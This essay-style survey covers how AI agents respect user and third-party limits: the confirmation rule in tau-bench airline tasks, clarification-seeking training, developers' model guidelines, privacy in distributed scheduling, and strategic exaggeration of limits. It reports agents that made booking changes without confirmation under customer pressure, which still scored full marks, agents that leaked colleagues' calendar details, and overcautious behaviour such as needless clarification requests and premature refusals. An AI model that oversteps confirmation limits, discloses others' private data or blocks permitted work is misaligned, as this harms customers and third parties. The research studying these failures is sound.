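A test that checks only the result can also miss a limit the agent broke. The policy in tau-bench's airline tasks requires an agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In *Concordat*, Sikaroudi (2026) told the simulated customers to answer the agent's first request for confirmation with pushback such as "just do it and stop asking", and to say yes only if it asked again.

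When customers were cooperative, Claude Haiku 5.5 followed the rule to get their confirmation before making changes in all 50 tasks. Under pressure, it made changes without confirmation in 29 of 128 runs, and the older GPT-4.1 did so in 13 of 50. In the first set of runs with Haiku, 13 tasks contained an unconfirmed change. Eight of these still received full marks because the benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and the bookings ended up correct.

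The score compares the database with the expected one, so an agent fails the task if it changes an order belonging to someone else with the same name. But the score can't show whether the agent read out somebody's address, or made a change before the person concerned had agreed to it.

Sikaroudi's program, also called Concordat, enforces the rule by withholding the tools that change bookings unless the customer's latest message contains a yes. The agent can look things up at any time. The agent made no unconfirmed changes in the pressure tests, but this was guaranteed because the program and the score used the same definition of a yes. A message such as "yes, but not that one" would also unlock the tools.

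The more informative result is that the restriction did little to reduce success. Haiku completed 105 of 128 runs with the program and 112 without it, and GPT-4.1 completed 22 of 50 with it and 20 without. Either difference could be due to chance. In most of the runs that Haiku passed only without the program, the restricted Haiku had transferred the customer to a human after the customer repeatedly refused to say yes. Sikaroudi then instructed the agent to explain why it needed a yes and ask again, but tested these instructions only with GPT-4.1.

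The agent could read the airline's rule in its instructions, and the customer was there to object. The same technique could still protect outsiders if it enforced a general rule, like the earlier one about leaving other people's boxes alone unless their owners have agreed. The program would then need a reliable way to identify each box's owner and record their answer.

### Training agents to ask

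Instructions alone don't seem to teach a model when to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small model a prompt that let it choose between asking and answering. It asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. After training on example conversations, the model gave better answers but never asked anything.

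Their method, CIGAsk, rewards the model for three things. The first is the accuracy of its final answer. The second is how much the user's reply to each question helped:

$$\mathrm{IG}=\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^{*}\mid\text{conversation with the reply})-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^{*}\mid\text{conversation without it})$$

Here y* is the correct answer, and P_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it. If a reply raises this probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method multiplies the gain by 0.3, which adds about 0.42 to the reward. A vague question whose answer leaves the probability unchanged adds zero. Because the reference model is fixed, the value of a reply doesn't change as the trained model does.

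The third part depends on whether the original question was ambiguous.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification in 87% of ambiguous cases, such as a question that leaves out the year, and in 26% of clear ones. The score for its answers rose from 0.58 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match.

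The 26% matters more than it may appear to because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would ask for clarification about 140 times when it needed to and 218 times when it didn't, so about three in five of its requests would be needless.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a similar reward to agents that use tools. They trained a separate model, the clarifier, to watch the agent's tool calls and decide whether to ask the user a question. Its reward was the increase in the probability it gave to the user's true goal. During training, the simulated user gave details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the clarifier couldn't earn a reward by asking "Can you tell me more?"

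Across five agents, the clarifier raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps per task. In a more detailed test on retail and airline tasks, training cut the clarifier's interventions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task.

| Clarifier | Average success | Times it stepped in per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained to ask questions that a judge rates highly | 13.2% | 2.9 |
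| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Well-phrased questions did more harm than good when they didn't get the missing information. Even the best clarifier left more than 80% of tasks unfinished. It also runs only after a tool call, which is too late if that call has already deleted somebody's files.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, used a prompt instead of training. At each step, the prompt makes the agent rate its confidence in the next action and its doubt about whether the request is complete. If the doubt reaches a threshold, the agent asks for clarification. Matsnev tested the method on a set of tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. In a simulated household, its F1 score was 73% higher than that of a prompt that asked for a single confidence figure. F1 combines the share of the agent's clarification requests that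 were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked.

All three methods concern what the user wants. Suppose the user tells a robot to move the taped box from the corridor to the storeroom. The request is complete and the action is easy, so neither of Matsnev's numbers gives the robot a reason to ask. Learning who owns the box would hardly change the probability of the user's goal, so Deng and colleagues' reward for that question would be about zero. If CIGAsk's training data labelled the request as clear, asking about the owner would carry a penalty of 0.3.

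Training of this kind could therefore make agents less likely to ask on an outsider's behalf, although none of the three studies tested this. The reward could instead measure how much a reply reveals about other people's limits, but this would require collecting training examples in which those limits are known. Ordinary training has a related gap. Chen and colleagues note that training on people's preferences usually combines their feedback into one objective, without representing each person's own wishes and authority.

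### What developers' rules say about outsiders

Developers do address outsiders in their guidelines for model behavior. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), under the new version a model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions, consider the circumstances of those affected, and follow relevant social and professional norms.

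Outsiders have no right to give the model instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A colleague whose files are in a shared folder is not in that chain, so the model has to rely on its judgment about harm and norms to protect that colleague. This should work for files that obviously belong to someone else. It helps less when the owner is stricter than is customary, because the harm is then hard to foresee and the norm permits what the owner forbids.

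The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 generally puts ethics ahead of helpfulness, and says Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. It advises particular caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also suggests ways to reduce the delay, such as making choices reversible and continuing with other work.

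Of the 17 models in AgentAbstain, only Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable at holding back when it should than at acting when it should. The benchmark can't show whether the constitution contributed to this, and the model still failed about a fifth of the tasks in which it should have held back. Advice to pause before a destructive action also works only if the model recognises the action as destructive. Cancelling an order, for example, looks the same to the agent whether the order belongs to the requester or to someone else with the same name.

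It is also unclear how much OpenAI's revision will change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. He objects that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more instructive example would be one in which the user's request is clear and the tools show nothing wrong, but a stranger might still object.

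## Several holders with private or conflicting limits

A meeting of three people has to fit three calendars, but each person's assistant can see only one. Even if all three assistants try to respect every limit, none can confirm alone that a given hour fits all three calendars.

Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem. In the definition given by Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh (2016), in *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications*, each agent controls some variables, such as the time at which it books the meeting. The agents look for the joint plan σ with the lowest total cost:

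$$\sigma^{*}=\arg\min_{\sigma}\ \sum_i f_i(\sigma),\qquad f_i(\sigma)\in[0,\infty)\cup\{\bot\}$$

Each f is a cost function, and ⊥ means "not allowed". An errand its owner would move for a penalty of 2 adds 2 to the function's value for that hour, while a hospital appointment makes the value ⊥. Adding any number to ⊥ gives ⊥, so lower values elsewhere can't make up for a broken limit. Another function has the value ⊥ unless everyone books the same hour.

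Each agent knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables. The agents have to exchange messages to find a plan, and those messages reveal parts of their calendars. Some algorithms work faster by handing part of the problem to one agent, which then sees the others' limits.

### What each message reveals

Suppose Dana, Eli and Fay want to meet at 9, 11, 2 or 4. Each hour is free or busy, so each person has 16 possible calendars. A message that halves the number of possible calendars reveals one bit. *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) measures privacy by the possibilities others cannot rule out. *Privacy in Distributed Meeting Scheduling* (Brito and Meseguer) uses entropy, which gives the same number of bits if all the remaining calendars are equally likely.

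Dana is busy at 11, Eli at 9 and 4, and Fay at 11 and 4. Dana's assistant proposes her free hours in order, and everyone knows it does this.

| Message | What the receiver learns | Calendars still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dana proposes 9 | Dana is free at 9 | Dana's: 16 → 8 |
| Eli refuses | Eli is busy at 9 | Eli's, for Dana: 16 → 8 |
| Fay accepts | Fay is free at 9 | Fay's, for Dana: 16 → 8 |
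| Dana proposes 2 | Dana is free at 2 and busy at 11 | Dana's: 8 → 2 |
| | Fay also learns that Eli refused 9 | Eli's, for Fay: 16 → 8 |
| Eli accepts | Eli is free at 2 | Eli's, for Dana: 8 → 4 |
| Fay accepts | Fay is free at 2 | Fay's, for Dana: 8 → 4 |
| Dana confirms 2 | Eli and Fay learn that the other is free at 2 | Fay's, for Eli: 16 → 8; Eli's, for Fay: 8 → 4 |

Together these messages reveal 13 bits out of a possible 24. Dana reveals the most, 3 bits to each of the others, although she never mentions a busy hour. If her assistant proposed her free hours in random order, skipping 11 o'clock would not show that she was busy then, and the total would fall to 11 bits.

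Eli and Fay could instead send Dana their whole calendars and let her announce the earliest hour that suits everyone. This reveals about 12.8 bits, nearly the same total. But Dana now knows both of their full calendars, while they know little about hers. Spreading the work among the agents changed who was exposed, but it didn't make the group's calendars more private overall.

Maheswaran and colleagues found that decentralised algorithms can lose more privacy than sending everything to one agent. When three agents scheduled two meetings, sending everything to one agent lost a third of the privacy the group could lose. A decentralised algorithm called OptAPO lost at least two thirds, because its agents begin by telling their neighbours their constraints. Another, SynchBB, lost between 45% and 90% on five of the six measures they tried. It lost less on the sixth, so the ranking depends partly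 on what people mind others knowing.

Cryptography can hide the messages themselves, but its protection is limited. *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making* (2014) tests a method that requires a majority of the agents not to pool what they know, so it could guarantee nothing with only two agents. No method can hide what the result implies. For example, once the meeting is set for 2, each participant knows that the others were free then.

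### Language models with private calendars

In CalBench, Zou and colleagues gave each of five language-model agents a calendar with 16 slots. The agents had to schedule five meetings, one at a time, each involving three of them. They exchanged messages and then booked separately. A meeting counted only if all three participants chose the same slot and no earlier meeting was disrupted. The researchers ensured that all 90 tasks were solvable, and a conventional solver that saw every calendar and meeting in advance found the best solution to each.

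The table covers the half of the tasks in which errands had different penalties. Avoidable cost is the penalty an agent incurred beyond its share of the solver's plan, counting only meetings that took place. Unevenness is how far an agent's extra burden was from the group's average. To measure disclosure, the researchers asked the agents after each round how their beliefs about the other calendars had changed. They counted the changes towards the truth, in slots, and subtracted an allowance of five.

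| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Unevenness | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |

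The models that revealed the most also scheduled the most meetings, but the agents worked in mixed teams, so each model's result depends partly on its partners. Llama's low cost is less impressive than it looks, because an unscheduled meeting displaces nothing. Across both halves of the benchmark, 26% of the agents that scheduled all their meetings still had a higher cost than the solver's plan required.

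GPT-5.4 Mini offered slots as often as the other models did, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6% of messages, compared with 29% for the others. Its teammates then had little information for deciding who should move an errand, and the burden fell unevenly. As with Dana, those who spoke first disclosed more, at 4.7 slots per meeting compared with 3.8 for later speakers, with no clear difference in cost.

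None of the agents in these games revealed why a slot was taken. In an earlier set of 504 games, 35 of nearly 37,000 messages did, for example by mentioning a medical appointment. Agents also disclosed one colleague's costs to another, which the first colleague could not have prevented by being discreet.

Zou and colleagues ran four fixed protocols on the same tasks, and the results show the trade-off more clearly. The protocols' disclosure scores use a different scale from the models' scores.

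| Protocol | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants send the organiser all their costs | 100% | 0.32 | 12.4 |
| Participants score up to 12 slots at a time | 99% | 0.46 | 23.6 |
| Participants accept or refuse one slot at a time | 63% | 3.64 | 0.1 |
| Participants score at most two slots at a time | 49% | 2.08 | 0 |

The zero reflects another allowance, since even one offer reveals a free slot. Protocols that revealed very little left a third to a half of the meetings unscheduled. But more disclosure didn't always produce a better schedule. Scoring 12 slots at a time revealed nearly twice as much as sending everything to one organiser, and the schedule was slightly worse. Even full disclosure produced a worse schedule than the solver, which was given the later meetings in advance.

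### Requests and promises in place of facts

A partner often needs to know only what follows from a private fact. Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GenCoord* with pairs of agents in the video game Minecraft. One agent sees an order for a crafting table, and only its partner sees which of them has to build it. Each message lists the steps the sender will take and the steps it wants its partner to take. The partner can accept, refuse or propose a different division of the work.

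| Model | Form of message | Tasks completed | Output tokens | Median time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small local model | Short requests | 128 of 128 | 79 | 2.3 s |
| Small local model | The same requests, written out in full | 128 of 128 | 268 | 7.1 s |
| Small local model | Dialogue | 128 of 128 | 266 | 7.1 s |
| DeepSeek | Short requests | 768 of 768 | 100 | 4.4 s |
| DeepSeek | Dialogue | 766 of 768 | 276 | 5.5 s |

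With the small model, short requests cut the time to agree by 68% and the data sent between the agents by 93%. Brevity made the difference, because the same requests took as long as dialogue when the model wrote them out in full. Planning several steps ahead also helped. On unfamiliar kinds of task, agents that agreed on a whole sequence of steps succeeded 98.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% for those that agreed on one step at a time.

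Zhu and colleagues measured time and computation but not privacy. In their tasks, the private fact had two possible values and each led to a different request, so anyone who saw the request could infer the fact. A request reveals less when many different facts could lead to it. For example, if Eli's assistant asks for 2 o'clock, nobody learns whether he spends the morning at a hospital or a job interview.

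An agent that receives only a request also can't check whether the request fits the reason behind it. When the researchers replaced the partner's correct reply with the wrong one, the DeepSeek agents carried out all 403 agreements they reached but got none of the 480 tasks right, because the wrong agent did the building. The experiments used two agents in worlds that didn't change, and messages always arrived.

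An agent can also promise an effect. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, give the example of an agent that promises to free a shared tool by a certain time. Its partner can then plan to use the tool without knowing what the agent does until then. They define such a commitment by a set of promised states Φ, a deadline T and a probability p. The agent must follow a policy π for which

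$$\Pr_{\pi}(S_T\in\Phi\mid S_0=s_0;\,k)\ \ge\ p\quad\text{for every }k$$

where k runs over all the versions of its environment that the agent considers possible. Within that promise it may do what it likes, and Zhang and colleagues have it choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

The promise applies to the plan as a whole, which makes replanning risky. Suppose a robot promises with a probability of 0.8 that it will have cleared a corridor by 3 o'clock. The first hour goes well 70% of the time, and the robot can then be sure of finishing. Otherwise its chance is 0.5 at best. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, so it can make the promise. Now suppose that after a good first hour it replans, aims for only a 0.8 chance of finishing, and uses the spare time for something else. Its overall chance falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71, which breaks the promise. To keep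 the overall chance at 0.8, it has to aim for at least 0.93 after a good first hour.

With a promise, neither side has to explain itself, but if the promise comes with a probability, the holder can't easily tell whether it was honest. One failure is no evidence against a promise of 0.8, and even five failures in ten would happen about 3% of the time with a robot that kept its promise. A promise of 0.8 is also a soft limit, so an owner with glass in the corridor should insist on a probability much closer to 1.

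### When exaggeration pays

CalBench assumes that agents report truthfully, but a holder may do better by overstating a limit if the others then have to give way. Suppose Eli and Fay can meet only at 8 in the morning or 6 in the evening. Eli prefers the evening and Fay the morning, but both could manage either time. Each gets 4 points for meeting at their preferred time, 2 for meeting at the other time, and 0 for not meeting. If both are honest, the scheduler tosses a coin. If one claims that a time is impossible, the scheduler picks the other time. If each rules out the other's preferred time, there is no meeting. Eli's average points are listed first.

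| | Fay is honest | Fay overstates |
|---|---|---|
| Eli is honest | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Eli overstates | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

If Fay is honest, Eli gains a point by overstating a limit. If both reason this way and neither knows what the other will do, each overstates a third of the time in the stable outcome. They then average 2.67 points, less than if both were honest, and one meeting in nine never happens. If the scheduler reacts by doubting such claims, someone who really can't come at 8 suffers most.

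People can also exaggerate their limits through behaviour. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several people's demonstrations and tries to match their average. Suppose Eli wants it to stay 1 metre from the furniture and Fay wants 3. If both demonstrate honestly, the robot stays 2 metres away. If Fay demonstrates 5 instead, the average is 3, as she wanted. Eli can respond by demonstrating 0, but Fay can then demonstrate 6. The stricter person wins because a distance can't go below 0 but has no upper limit. The paper proves that a person can compute the best exaggeration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against it.

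Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired result. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that if people may have any preferences, a rule can ensure that nobody gains by misstating theirs only if it limits the result to two possible outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks at random among rules of these kinds. For example, the scheduler above could toss its coin regardless of what anyone claimed. Nobody would then gain by overstating a limit, but a person with a genuine limit would lose out half the time.

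Payments are one way to keep people from gaining by exaggeration. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays the amount that the others lose because that person takes part. Suppose the evening is worth 5 points more than the morning to Eli, while the morning is worth 3 more to Fay and 1 more to Dana. If everyone is honest, the evening wins by 5 to 4. If Fay claims 10, the morning wins. Without her, the evening would have won, and it was worth 4 more in total to Eli and Dana. Fay therefore pays 4 for a change worth 3 to her, so she would have done better to be honest.

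In its basic form, this requires everyone to disclose their full valuations. *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (2025) describes a version in which agents compute the candidate plans among themselves and report only how much they value each one. *A contract-based incentive mechanism for distributed meeting scheduling* also concludes that agents who value privacy can be induced to tell the truth.

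Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, replace money with convenience points, which people spread over the hours they prefer. They restrict the method to closed systems such as a company, which can hand out the points, tax them and stop people from trading them. Someone outside the system, such as the owner of a taped box who has never heard of it, has no points with which to express a limit.

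These mechanisms give people a reason to report honestly, but they don't make anyone's limit binding. Ephrati and colleagues' mechanism maximises total points, so it selects an outcome worth 0 and 11 points to two people over one worth 5 to each. Nobody can bid more points than they own, so the mechanism treats a limit as a preference, and several people who merely prefer an hour can together outbid someone who has to be at a hospital then.

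Another solution is to ensure that people lose something when they make false claims. In the model of Fickinger and colleagues, people live with the consequences of their own demonstrations. If rewards are whole numbers up to M, and people care more than M times as much about their own run as about the robot's, then no one gains by exaggerating under any rule. A smaller weight on their own run still helps. In a vote among three people with three options, the share of cases open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when people care equally about their own run and the robot's. Eli would have no reason to claim falsely that 8 o'clock was impossible if the claim also blocked that hour for everything else he wanted to do, and he lost more than 1 point as a result. A weaker aim is to cap what anyone can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)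 defines this aim for people who rate a model's answers.

### When no plan meets every limit

Limits can conflict even when everyone reports them honestly. Suppose a meeting can only be held at 9, 11 or 2, but Dana can't come at 9, Eli can't come at 11 and Fay can't come at 2. Every plan is assigned ⊥, so the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one to another. The same would be true if one plan broke one limit and another broke ten. The agent can refuse to book the meeting, ask someone to relax a limit, or rank the limits and break the lowest-ranked one.

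Refusing respects everyone's limits and doesn't require judging whose matter more. It suits optional tasks and cases where the harm would be irreparable. But it lets any holder veto the task, which rewards holders for exaggerating their limits, and an agent may refuse too soon. In CalBench, a full schedule always existed, yet the protocol that tried one slot at a time left more than a third of meetings unbooked. The protocol may have placed earlier meetings awkwardly or missed a change that nobody would have minded. Before refusing, an agent should check that the limits actually conflict and that its earlier choices aren't the obstacle.

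Asking is the only response that can remove a limit without breaking it. In the example, a yes from any one of the three is enough. In that one-slot protocol, which Zou and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Modi and Veloso, if a new meeting needs an occupied slot, the agents ask everyone in the old meeting to accept another time. If they can't find one, the old meeting goes back to where it was. The drawback of asking is that the most obliging person tends to be asked repeatedly. An agent could keep track of who gave way last time, or ask all three privately so that nobody has to refuse in front of the others.

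An agent can still rank the limits when nobody answers in time. Sometimes it can't refuse, as in the house with the flooding cellar, where waiting also broke a limit. It can rank limits by replacing ⊥ with a finite penalty for each, as in the weighted problems that Fioretto and colleagues describe, and minimising the sum. Many small breaches can then outweigh a grave one, since three with a penalty of 2 add up to more than one with a penalty of 5. A strict order of priority avoids this, but an agent following it would let any number of cellars flood to protect the top-ranked limit.

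Someone has to choose how conflicting limits are ranked, and that ranking can override the limits of people who never agreed to it. A company can ask its staff to accept a ranking in advance. A robot in a stranger's house can't do this, so it should rank limits only when refusing to act would also break one. Ranking by public facts at least gives people nothing to exaggerate. Modi and Veloso studied strategies for "bumping" earlier meetings, and in the version used in CalBench, a new meeting may displace an old one only if the old one has fewer other participants. Nobody can get around that rule by claiming urgency, but it would also let a routine meeting of four displace a conversation between two people about one person's medical leave.
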